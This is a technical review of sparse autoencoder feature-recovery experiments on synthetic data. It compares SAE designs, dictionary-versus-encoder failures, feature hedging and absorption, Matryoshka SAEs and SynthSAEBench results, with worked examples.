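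### The test with 3,200 atoms

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives the clearest example of reconstruction without recovery. Its test used 3,200 independent atoms in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The four SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) each had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of atoms and the sparsity of the data. An atom counted as recovered if its nearest latent had a similarity above 0.8.

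| | Variance explained | Atoms recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies: TopK | – | 99.9% |
| Equal frequencies: the other three | about 67% | almost none |
| Uneven frequencies: TopK | about 71% | 43% |
| Uneven frequencies: the other three | about 71% | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 atoms. The others' explained variance of 67 per cent isn't impressive here, because a random dictionary of the same size could do better if a greedy method chose the latents for each point. The best remaining latent typically has a similarity of about a third with the unexplained part of the point, so each pick removes roughly a tenth of the remaining variance. Twenty picks leave about 0.9²⁰ = 12 per cent, so random directions could explain nearly 90 per cent.

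The data fail the rule of thumb for decoding, and a one-layer encoder would do badly on them even with the true dictionary. If a TopK encoder had the true atoms as its rows, interference on each latent would have a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, compared with a typical coefficient of 1. By the same normal approximation as in the example with 16,384 atoms, only about seven of the 20 latents that fired would be correct.

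TopK nevertheless found nearly every direction, so the dictionary was learnable and the other three designs failed to learn it. The test scores only directions, so it can't show whether any of the four would produce good codes on easier data.

It is less clear why the other three failed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* attributes TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But TopK and BatchTopK recovered practically the same share of atoms on Tang and colleagues' easily decodable data, so a hard limit on each input isn't always necessary.

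Crowding can't be the whole explanation either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, which passes the rule of thumb. With k = 20, TopK reached a mean nearest-latent similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. This ranking fits poorly with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that Matryoshka SAEs had the best directions of the five designs they trained. They didn't include TopK and used a different score, but training differences may matter as much as the designs.

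When atom frequencies were uneven, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent atoms. Under the log-uniform distribution, the most frequent 8 per cent of atoms account for about 55 per cent of the variance, and the most frequent 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent. TopK looks mediocre when scored by the number of atoms recovered, although the atoms it missed hardly ever appear. Those atoms still matter to someone looking for a rare but important concept, so a study should report recovery by frequency as well as overall.

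### Why directions and firing favour different L0 values

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports both kinds of score for 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, with five designs each trained at seven L0 values between 15 and 45. The MCC on directions stayed high at high L0, while F1 peaked and then fell for most designs. Shi and colleagues conclude that the best sparsity setting depends on which part of recovery a study evaluates.

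F1 falls because extra latents add more errors than correct detections. Suppose 25 active atoms have latents. An SAE that fires 25 latents and gets 22 right has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.88. If it fires 45 and gets 24 right, recall rises to 0.96, but precision drops to 0.53 and F1 to 0.69. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that recall rose and precision fell as L0 increased. The best mean F1 of any SAE was about 0.88, while supervised classifiers reached 0.974.

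These extra firings affect the directions less than they affect F1. F1 counts a firing of 0.01 the same as a firing of 5, but during training each firing pulls on the latent's decoder column in proportion to the latent's output. Extra firings tend to be weak and often occur on unrelated points, so their pulls are small and partly cancel.

Setting L0 too low harms the directions more than setting it too high, because each latent then has to cover several atoms. *Sparse but Wrong* found in its experiments that too high an L0 also produces mixed latents, so a high L0 doesn't guarantee a high MCC. The average similarity between decoder columns was lowest at the true L0, which suggests a way to choose L0 without knowing the atoms.

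An SAE with the best directions may therefore detect features poorly, and tuning L0 to improve one score can make the other worse. Raising the threshold at which a latent counts as firing can recover some of the lost precision without retraining.

### What a study should report

At a minimum, a study that tests recovery on synthetic data should report:

1. The number of atoms, dimensions and latents, the distribution of active atoms, and how well a decoder with the true dictionary recovers the codes.
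2. Explained variance, next to the value for an SAE that uses the true atoms.
3. MCC on directions with one-to-one matching, and the share of atoms above a stated threshold, both overall and by frequency.
4. Precision, recall and F1, with the rule that pairs latents with atoms and the output above which a latent counts as firing.
5. The true and learned L0, the number of dead latents, and uniqueness.
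6. The same scores for a random SAE of the same size.
7. Results for several random seeds and a range of L0 values, with every score at each L0 and not only at its own best setting.

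## Finding which part failed: the dictionary or the encoder

A sparse autoencoder that returns the wrong codes may have learned the wrong dictionary, or its encoder may compute the wrong codes even with a good one. Training adjusts both at once, so the cause is hard to find afterwards. On synthetic data, researchers can supply the true version of one part and test the other by itself.

### Supplying half of the answer

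O'Neill and colleagues split the problem into three tests:

1. **True codes supplied.** The encoder learns to predict the codes directly, without a decoder. If it fails, the dictionary can't be the reason. Either the encoder is too simple, its training was inadequate, or the data don't determine the codes.
2. **True dictionary supplied.** Only the method of inferring the codes varies. If per-sample inference works and a trained encoder doesn't, the encoder is at fault. If every method fails, the data may be undecodable.
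3. **Neither supplied.** If a method that did well with the true dictionary now does badly, the problem is dictionary learning.

A further check on a trained SAE is to keep its dictionary and replace its encoder with per-sample inference. If the codes improve greatly, the dictionary was good and the encoder was the problem. If the codes stay poor, but the same inference would give good codes with the true dictionary, the learned dictionary is wrong.

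O'Neill and colleagues ran the three tests with 16 atoms, three of them active, in 8 dimensions. They compared the usual one-layer encoder with multilayer encoders, which have an extra hidden layer, and with two per-sample methods, inference-time optimisation and sparse coding. Inference-time optimisation keeps the SAE's dictionary and improves each input's code by gradient descent. Sparse coding has no encoder and learns its own dictionary.

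| Supplied | MCC on the codes |
|---|---|
| True codes | Widest multilayer encoder about 0.1 above the one-layer encoder |
| True dictionary | Multilayer encoders nearly 10% above the one-layer encoder; inference-time optimisation best |
| Neither | One-layer, multilayer and inference-time optimisation similar; sparse coding over 10% higher |

Inference-time optimisation gave the best codes with the true dictionary but barely helped with a learned one, which suggests that the learned dictionary was limiting the results. But the encoder seems to have influenced that dictionary, because when neither part was supplied, multilayer encoders and sparse coding both learned dictionaries that scored about 10 per cent higher than the SAE's.

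The sparse coding result is probably an underestimate, because O'Neill and colleagues used a basic gradient method. A standard solver for the lasso did better on both the codes and the dictionary. In their test with the true dictionary, the training loss they give for the encoders contains only the reconstruction error. If they trained without a sparsity penalty, little in the training favored the true code over others that reconstruct the data equally well.

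A larger version of the experiment used 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions, with 20 active atoms and 500,000 data points. The multilayer encoders' advantage grew slightly. This run supplied the true codes, so it does not show how well dictionary learning works at that size.

Making the atom frequencies uneven raised the multilayer encoders' MCC from about 0.6 to 0.8 when the codes were supplied, and raised the best score from about 0.75 to 0.85 when the dictionary was supplied. When neither was supplied, as in ordinary training, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Uneven frequencies therefore made the codes easier to infer but the dictionary harder to learn, which the scores from ordinary training alone would not have shown.

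### Replacing the encoder at larger sizes

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 atoms, with ten active at a time. Given the true dictionary, FISTA reached an MCC of at least 0.95 on the codes at every size, so the data were decodable.

They then ran FISTA with the dictionaries of trained SAEs, starting from either zero or the encoder's output. Most scores were between about 0.15 and 0.4, much like those of the original encoders. Both starting points gave the same result after 100 iterations, as expected for a convex problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the dictionary, whose atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions.

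The classical alternative, DL-FISTA, uses alternating minimisation with FISTA as the inference step. It did much better with small dictionaries, but its MCC fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 atoms. With 5,000 atoms, the average similarity between learned and true atoms was about 0.25 for DL-FISTA and between 0.2 and 0.35 across methods. Random directions would score about as well. The best matches from a random dictionary would have an average similarity of about 0.3 if the number of dimensions was about 124, as it would be under the rule of thumb for decoding.

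A shortage of data may explain much of this failure. The comparison across sizes used 5,000 training points, so with 5,000 atoms, each atom appeared only about ten times. A learner could also memorise the data by giving every training point its own latent. It would then reconstruct every point perfectly with one active latent, and the L1 norm of the codes would be a little over a third of its true value. This useless dictionary would therefore have a lower loss than the true one.

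DL-FISTA's results with 100 atoms fit this explanation. It scored about 0.5 when trained on 100 points, where each atom also appears about ten times, and 0.98 when trained on 1,000 points. Its failure with large dictionaries therefore doesn't show that classical dictionary learning can't scale.

With 100 atoms, the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45, even with up to 100,000 data points, and the JumpReLU SAEs got worse with more data. But the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 per cent of their latents when only 10 per cent of the atoms were active. Their sparsity penalty was probably far too small, so their poor dictionaries are weak evidence about well-tuned SAEs.

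### Testing unseen combinations

A trained encoder can also learn which atoms usually appear together and fail when the combinations change. To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues restricted which atoms could appear with atom 1. In training, atom 1 appeared only with atoms from the first half of the dictionary. In the test, it was always active and appeared only with atoms from the second half. The learner had seen every atom before, but not these combinations. The task was to predict whether the coefficient of atom 1 was above 0.5.

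The three atoms in the plane show how an encoder can be perfect in training and still fail this test. Suppose the training data contain atoms 1 and 2 together, or atoms 2 and 3 together, and the encoder row for atom 1 is

w = (1, 0.577).

The row's inner products with the three atoms are 1, 0 and −1. When atoms 1 and 2 are active, the row returns z₁. When atoms 2 and 3 are active, it returns −z₃, which ReLU sets to zero. The latent is therefore correct on every training point.

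For the unseen pair of atoms 1 and 3, the same row returns z₁ − z₃. For the code (0.9, 0, 0.6) this is 0.3, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives the wrong answer. If coefficients are uniform between 0 and 1, this classifier is right on 62.5 per cent of the new points. Per-sample inference with non-negative coefficients still finds the correct code, because it doesn't depend on which pairs appeared in training.

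In the experiments, FISTA with the true dictionary predicted the label correctly about 97 per cent of the time at every size, although its MCC on the codes fell as low as 0.83. When DL-FISTA learned a good dictionary, it reached 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for a linear classifier on the raw data. SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over the raw data.

DL-FISTA's scores fell on both familiar and unseen combinations as the dictionary grew, which is what a bad dictionary would cause. The SAEs scored much lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones, which suggests that their encoders relied on familiar combinations.

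A more powerful trained encoder didn't solve this. In the three-atom setting, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder. The codes became nearly perfect on combinations seen in training, but the encoder still assigned every point from the unseen pair to a support from training.

### Evidence that the encoder also matters

Barin-Pacela and colleagues draw partly conflicting conclusions. They mainly blame the dictionary, but when they vary the number of dimensions, they write that "the amortised encoder remains the bottleneck". That comparison can't support this claim, because the SAEs differ from the better methods in both their dictionaries and their inference. The same problem affects their claim that more data doesn't close the amortisation gap.

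The TopK results with 100 atoms are better evidence that the encoder was at fault. The learned atoms had an average similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, yet only about half of the latents that fired were correct. The encoder's codes had an MCC of at most about 0.45 on familiar combinations. Replacing the encoder with FISTA while keeping the same dictionary raised the MCC to about 0.87, even on unseen combinations.

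Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat TopK as an exception, but they also report in their appendix consistent, mostly small gains from replacing the encoder in other cases. With 5,000 atoms and a better-chosen L1 penalty, FISTA raised the MCC of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond SAEs* that the results are mixed because replacing the encoder helps only if the dictionary is already good. They tested 16 settings in 768 dimensions, combining four dictionary sizes with four levels of imbalance in atom frequencies. About 60 atoms were active at a time, independently of one another, and there was no noise. The table shows their results for equally frequent atoms.

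| SAE | Atoms | Similarity of learned to true atoms | MCC on codes, encoder | MCC on codes, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

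With 3,072 atoms, both SAEs had found almost the right dictionary, and most of the remaining error came from the encoder. With 12,288 atoms, TopK's dictionary scored barely above the roughly 0.14 expected from a random one, and better inference made no difference.

The results also show that well-tuned SAEs can learn thousands of atoms. ReLU did better than TopK on the larger dictionaries when all atoms were equally frequent, but TopK did better when frequencies were most uneven. Whether the encoder or the dictionary is the bottleneck depends on the setting, so researchers need to run the test on their own data.

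### How matching pursuit hides a bad dictionary

A stronger encoder can improve reconstruction without finding better codes. To find out why matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct SynthSAEBench data so well despite their poor MCC and F1, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions while keeping 25 latents active. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap, most SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, even as their MCC and F1 fell.

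Even random latents explain more of the variance when there are fewer dimensions. By a rough calculation, 25 latents picked greedily from 4,096 random ones explain about 72 per cent of the variance in 256 dimensions, 35 per cent in 768 and 19 per cent in 1,536. A method that can search for useful overlaps therefore needs the true atoms least when there are few dimensions and superposition is strongest.

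Greedy selection also makes errors that later picks can cover up. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the general formula for two overlapping atoms. If the overlap is 0.5 and the true coefficients are 3 and 2, matching pursuit works as follows:

1. It picks the first atom and gives it a coefficient of 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, which is too high.
2. It picks the second atom and gives it 1.5, which is too low.
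3. The unexplained part is now −a₁ + 0.5a₂. Lowering the first coefficient would help, but the method doesn't revise earlier picks downwards. If it has another pick to make, it chooses whichever latent points most nearly in this direction.

The third latent improves the reconstruction but makes the support wrong. FISTA adjusts all the coefficients together, so it can lower the first coefficient and remove latents that are no longer needed.

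Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders may generally overfit in this way, and that this may be why simple encoders are hard to beat. Their experiment doesn't establish this general claim, because it tested only one greedy method, on SAEs with too few latents for all the atoms. With too few latents, even perfect ones would leave some error, and a stronger encoder can reduce that error by using the wrong latents.

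The true codes are a better solution when the dictionary has room for every atom and the data contain no noise, because they then reconstruct the data perfectly. Per-sample inference did well under these conditions in the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues. When the data are noisy or the dictionary lacks some atoms, per-sample inference can also fit the noise or the signal from the missing atoms.

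### Replacing the encoder during training

Replacing the encoder after training tests whether the original encoder computes the wrong codes for the finished dictionary, but not whether it caused errors in the dictionary during training. Each dictionary update depends on the current codes, so an encoder that keeps activating the wrong latents also moves their atoms in the wrong directions.

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) argue in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* that the shared encoder causes several faults that look like dictionary problems, including dead latents and feature splitting, in which several latents divide up one concept. Increasing sparsity usually made several of these faults worse at once, while variants that relied partly or wholly on per-sample inference reduced them. Their own method, LocA-SAE, is a compromise that takes less compute and groups latents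 with similar directions.

Choi and colleagues removed the encoder from training altogether. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), repeats four steps:

1. Use FISTA to infer non-negative codes with the current dictionary.
2. Keep the latents that FISTA selected, and refit their coefficients without the L1 penalty.
3. Find pairs of latents that are active on the same data point and have very similar directions.
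4. Hold the codes fixed and update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, plus a penalty on the similar pairs.

Refitting corrects the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. For a signal in the plane with code (3, 2, 0) and a penalty weight of 0.25, FISTA converges to (2.5, 1.5, 0), which has the right support, and refitting restores the true values. Without refitting, each dictionary update would use coefficients that are too small. The separate penalty on similar pairs discourages several latents from learning the same atom.

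ConSDL recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where all six SAE designs tested for comparison did worse. One of the six was a matching pursuit SAE, so some forms of per-sample inference help more than others.

This result also shows that alternating between updating the codes and the dictionary can work with more than 12,000 atoms. Choi and colleagues used a million data points, so even the rarest atom in their hardest setting would appear about 500 times, compared with about five times for each atom in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' largest setting. The extra data may therefore account for some of ConSDL's advantage over DL-FISTA. Choi and colleagues couldn't run DL-FISTA stably enough to compare the two directly. They also tested the separate effects of refitting and the similarity penalty only on activations from real models.

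Per-sample inference slows training. With 12,288 latents, ConSDL took about ten times as long per training input as a TopK SAE. Starting from an SAE's dictionary may shorten training. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' setting with 100 atoms, DL-FISTA raised the MCC from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds when it started from a TopK dictionary, but needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94 from a random start. With 5,000 atoms and only 5,000 data points, starting from the SAE's dictionary gave no useful advantage.

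None of ConSDL's synthetic tests included noise, correlated atoms or a dictionary too small for all the atoms. Running ConSDL on SynthSAEBench would test the last two. If its MCC and F1 rose along with its explained variance, that would show it avoids the overfitting seen in matching pursuit.

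## Correlated, nested and rare features

Most recovery theorems assume that atoms fire independently or nearly so, but real concepts often don't. Some tend to appear together, and a specific concept such as "golden retriever" never appears without the general one, "dog". In these cases, an SAE can reach a lower loss with the wrong latents than with the right ones. The examples below use orthogonal atoms with coefficients of 1, so they involve no superposition.

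### Too few latents

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) starts with the smallest case, an SAE with one latent and data with two atoms. Suppose a₁ appears alone on 30 per cent of points and with a₂ on another 10 per cent, and a₂ never appears alone. A latent that exactly matches a₁ misses a₂ on those 10 per cent, so its average squared error is 0.1.

Changing the decoder column to a₁ + 0.25a₂ lowers the error, even if the latent still outputs 1 whenever a₁ is active. The error is then 0.25² on the first group of points and 0.75² on the second, which averages to

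0.3 × 0.0625 + 0.1 × 0.5625 = 0.075.

If the encoder row is tilted as well, the latent activates more strongly when a₂ is present. The best latent with matching row and column is about 0.96a₁ + 0.29a₂, with a loss of 0.070. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging. A sparsity penalty does little to prevent it here, because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same points as the correct one.

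The share of 0.25 is the fraction of a₁'s points on which a₂ is also active. More generally, if a latent outputs 1 exactly when a₁ is active and the decoder has a bias, the best column is

a₁ + [P(a₂ given a₁) − P(a₂ without a₁)]a₂.

This formula gives the same signs that Chanin and colleagues found when they trained one-latent SAEs on four kinds of data, with a₁ active on 25 per cent of points.

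| Relation between atoms | P(a₂ given a₁) | P(a₂ without a₁) | Share of a₂ by the formula | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Only a₁; the bias learned 0.2a₂ |
| Nested | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | a₁ plus about a quarter as much a₂ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | a₁ plus some a₂, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a₁ minus some a₂, whatever the penalty |

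The penalty helps with positive correlation because a tilted encoder row also fires when a₂ appears alone, which increases the loss. With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated atoms correctly, so the mixing came from having only one latent.

A narrow SAE leaves out mainly rare atoms, because they contribute little to the loss. In SynthSAEBench, the most frequent atom contributes about 0.4 × 5² = 10 to the average squared length of a data point, and an atom at the lowest base rate contributes about 0.0005 × 4² = 0.008. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also found that its SAEs missed mainly rare atoms. Omitting these atoms does limited damage to the other latents. By the formula, if a parent has a hundred untracked children that each appear on 1 per cent of its points, the parent's latent has a similarity of 0.995 to the parent's atom. A single untracked child that appears on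 half of the parent's points would instead lower the similarity to 0.89.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had hedged, its decoder column should lose some of the new latents' directions. They found more of this loss than expected by chance at every width they tried on Gemma-2-2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and most of it at widths of 4,096 or fewer.

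### Nested features with a latent each

Giving the child its own latent creates a different problem, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named feature absorption. Suppose the parent a₁ appears alone on 20 per cent of points and with its child a₂ on 5 per cent. The SAE has two latents and can reconstruct everything perfectly in at least two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorbed parent |
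|---|---|---|
| Parent latent, encoder row | a₁ | a₁ − a₂ |
| Parent latent, decoder column | a₁ | a₁ |
| Child latent, encoder row | a₂ | a₂ |
| Child latent, decoder column | a₂ | a₁ + a₂ |
| Code when only the parent is active | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code when both are active | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average L1 norm | 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |

In the absorbed version, the parent's latent switches off whenever the child is active, and the child's column supplies the parent's direction instead. This uses one fewer active latent on 5 per cent of points without worsening reconstruction, so it lowers the sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues proved that the loss falls steadily as absorption increases from none to complete.

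Their proof allows the column a₁ + a₂ to have length √2. If every column must have length one, the child's latent has to output 1.41, and the average L1 norm is 0.27, still below the 0.30 without absorption. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption frees one of their k active latents to represent another atom.

In the accompanying experiment, an SAE with four latents learned four independent atoms perfectly. When one atom could fire only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed pattern for that pair and still learned the other two correctly. Partial absorption occurred even without strict nesting. When the child appeared without its parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent's latent still fired alongside the child, but with an output of 0.67 instead of 1. A test that only checks whether a latent fires would miss this, so *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs trained on language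 models, includes a way to detect it.

On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Widening an SAE to reduce hedging can therefore increase absorption.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for something else, the loss of the children in favour of one shared direction. Each of their child atoms is the parent direction plus a separate direction of length α. When k children are active, encoding them separately costs kλ, where λ is the price of one active latent. Encoding only the parent costs λ plus an error of kα², which is cheaper once

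λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With two active children and α² = 0.5, the losses of the two codes are 2λ and λ + 1, so the threshold is λ = 1. In 30 synthetic settings, the observed threshold was within about 5 per cent of the formula, but this check only compared the losses of the two codes and involved no training. Trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. With one active child, the parent-only code never has the lower loss, so the result has little bearing on SynthSAEBench, where siblings are never active together.

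### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every atom still learns mixtures of atoms if too few latents can fire at once. For example, if two independent atoms are each active on 40 per cent of points, each appears alone on 24 per cent and both appear together on 16 per cent. With the true dictionary, a TopK SAE with two latents and k = 1 misses one atom whenever both are active, so its loss is 0.16.

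Now replace the first latent by (2a₁ + a₂)/√5 and keep the second at a₂. The first latent fires whenever a₁ is active and leaves an error of 0.2, whether or not a₂ is there too. The second still reconstructs a₂ perfectly when it appears alone. The loss is

0.24 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.08,

half that of the true dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* proves a general version for orthogonal atoms. If some points have more than k active atoms, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum, so training moves away from it.

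For TopK with no biases and an encoder that is the transpose of the decoder, the proof shows that the loss always favours adding a positive share of the missing atom. The paper's BatchTopK experiments gave a different result. They used five orthogonal atoms, each active 40 per cent of the time, with the fifth correlated with the other four, and started training from the true dictionary. With the correct L0 of 2, the SAE learned every atom. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four atoms gained a positive share of the fifth when the correlation was positive, a negative share when it was negative, and none when it was zero.

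The paper attributes the negative shares to the same theorem, which can't produce them, though the hedging formula can. BatchTopK drops the weakest outputs in a batch, regardless of how many other latents fire on the same point, so other atoms affect whether an atom goes missing mainly through their correlation.

A larger test had 50 orthogonal atoms with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was 5, every latent was a mixture of atoms, and the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true atoms under the same limit. When its L0 was 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct.

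Starting training with an L0 that is too high is safer than starting with one that is too low. SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the right atoms, while those whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong ones.

*Sparse but Wrong* trains SAEs at several values of L0 and picks the value with the lowest average absolute similarity between decoder columns. Mixing raises this average because two latents that each contain a share γ of the same extra atom have columns with a similarity of γ², even when their own atoms are orthogonal. The method still came close to the true L0 with 50 atoms in 40 dimensions. With 25 latents for the 50 atoms, the average similarity was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, which is the mean number of the 25 most frequent atoms that are active at once.

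On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best around that value. Some curves were nearly flat above it, so the paper recommends the method mainly for ruling out values that are too low. Slight mixing is also hard to detect in high-dimensional spaces, because random directions in 768 dimensions already have an average absolute similarity of about 0.03. Adding a share of 0.1 of the same atom to every latent would raise that average by only about 4 per cent.

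### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs, the best-tested remedy for absorption. They reduce absorption by requiring each of their nested dictionaries to reconstruct the input alone.

In the absorption example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent's latent. If that latent switches off when the child is active, the inner reconstruction misses both atoms on 5 per cent of points, an average error of 0.10. If it stays on, the inner reconstruction misses only the child, and the error is 0.05. Absorption now adds 0.05 to the reconstruction error. It still lowers the L1 penalty by 0.05λ at each of the two levels, so it reduces the total loss only if λ is above 0.5.

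However, the inner dictionary is itself a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. Adding 0.2 of the child to the parent's column would lower the inner error from 0.05 to 0.04. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues try to balance the two effects by giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. With one parent and three equally frequent children, a weight of 0.25 produced an almost perfect SAE. When the children appeared on 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the parent's points, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise weight, the SAE still absorbed the parent slightly when the rarest child was active and mixed a little of the most common child into the parent's column.

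On Gemma-2-2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved scores on sparse probing and two other measures, compared with both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. Scores on one related measure were better with higher weights, and the researchers couldn't explain why. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features from one run to the next.

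### How the failures show in the scores

The three worked examples produce different patterns in the usual scores. In the table, "similarity" is the similarity between each latent's decoder column and the atom that latent is meant to represent.

| Failure | Error of true atoms | Error of wrong latents | Similarity | Firing | Remedy with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.96 | Correct | More latents |
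| Absorption | 0 | 0 | Parent 1, child 0.71 | Parent's latent has a recall of 0.8 | Matryoshka training |
| L0 too low | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.89 and 1 | Second latent has a recall of 0.6 | Higher L0, or starting high and lowering it |

Explained variance improves in two of the cases and stays the same in the third, so it can't be used to detect any of them. Hedging mainly lowers the MCC on directions, but it can also lower precision when correlated atoms sometimes appear alone. Absorption lowers recall, but the damage may look small because a latent that always misses one rare child out of twenty still has a high F1.

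Absorption can also make it unclear which atom a latent matches. The absorbed child's column, a₁ + a₂, is equally close to both atoms, so a benchmark may pair it with the parent and score it as a parent detector with a recall of only 0.2.

### Results on SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench combines these problems with superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each of their five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per value. Matryoshka SAEs achieved the best F1, about 0.88, while JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well.

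Matryoshka SAEs did worse at the lowest L0 values, apparently because many of their latents almost never fired. Giving each level its own auxiliary loss for such latents reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

The benchmark may suit Matryoshka SAEs unusually well because its trees have 128 roots, 512 children and 2,048 grandchildren, and the first three Matryoshka levels contained the same numbers of latents. But Matryoshka SAEs also do well on language models, where the hierarchy is unknown and nobody can match the levels to it.

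The supervised classifiers for the 4,096 most frequent atoms detected them better than the SAEs did, with a mean F1 of 0.974. Each classifier is a logistic regression probe, which applies a linear map and a threshold, much like a single SAE latent. Encoder rows that detect these atoms well therefore exist, but the SAEs did not learn them.

The two scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise F1 and the SAE average covers whichever atoms the latents matched. A better-trained probe might exceed 0.974, but that score is still a useful target for an encoder that makes only one pass.

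The researchers also changed one property of the data at a time, with the SAEs' L0 fixed at 25:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger correlations (scale 0 to 0.25) | Explained variance rose except for Matryoshka; F1 fell slightly; MCC was mixed |
| More or fewer shared factors (1 to 100) | Almost no effect |
| Deeper hierarchy (two children per parent, six levels) | Matryoshka still had the best MCC and F1 |
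| Larger spread of coefficients (standard deviation 0.5 to 10) | MCC rose; F1 and explained variance fell |

At the largest coefficient spreads, ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best MCC, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso couldn't explain. So the ranking of designs changes more when coefficients are very uneven than when the hierarchy is different.

The small effect of correlation doesn't show that SAEs tolerate it well. The generator shrinks its shared factors when they become too large, which by a rough calculation keeps the typical correlation between two atoms' underlying variables below about 0.08 at every setting. The five-atom experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* used correlations of 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that superposition and hierarchy, which is an extreme form of correlation, hide the effect of the weaker random correlations.

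### Is a narrow SAE a fair test?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend using 4,096 latents for 16,384 atoms against the objection that having too few latents makes imperfect results inevitable. They argue that the shortage is realistic, and they want designs that recover some features cleanly even when there isn't room for all of them.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the benchmark, because an SAE whose latents matched 4,096 of the atoms would still score perfectly on MCC and F1. But the hedging example shows that the reconstruction loss favours mixtures when latents are scarce. A better optimiser would not fix that, so the low scores are partly due to the loss, not only the SAE designs.

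The objection is stronger against conclusions about causes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the imperfect recovery to SAE architectures and training, but their ablations don't vary the number of latents. Wider SAEs should hedge less and absorb more. Training the same designs with 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents would help show how much of the gap to the probes comes from the shortage of latents and how much from the hierarchy.

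## What synthetic results say about real representations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat SynthSAEBench as a minimum test, because nobody should expect an SAE design that fails on it to work on a real model, whose features may be less regular.

### When failure carries over

This argument works only if the synthetic data are no harder than the real activations. The test with 3,200 atoms in 100 dimensions may not meet that condition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses 32 atoms per dimension because SAEs on language models often have about that many latents per dimension, and argues that more realistic data would only be harder.

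But difficulty depends more on the number of active atoms. The SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B in the same paper have 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions, with 160 latents active in the main comparison. If those numbers described the true features, the rule of thumb for decoding would require about 1,960 dimensions, so 2,304 would be enough. The synthetic data have only half the dimensions the rule requires, so an SAE could fail on them and still work on Gemma.

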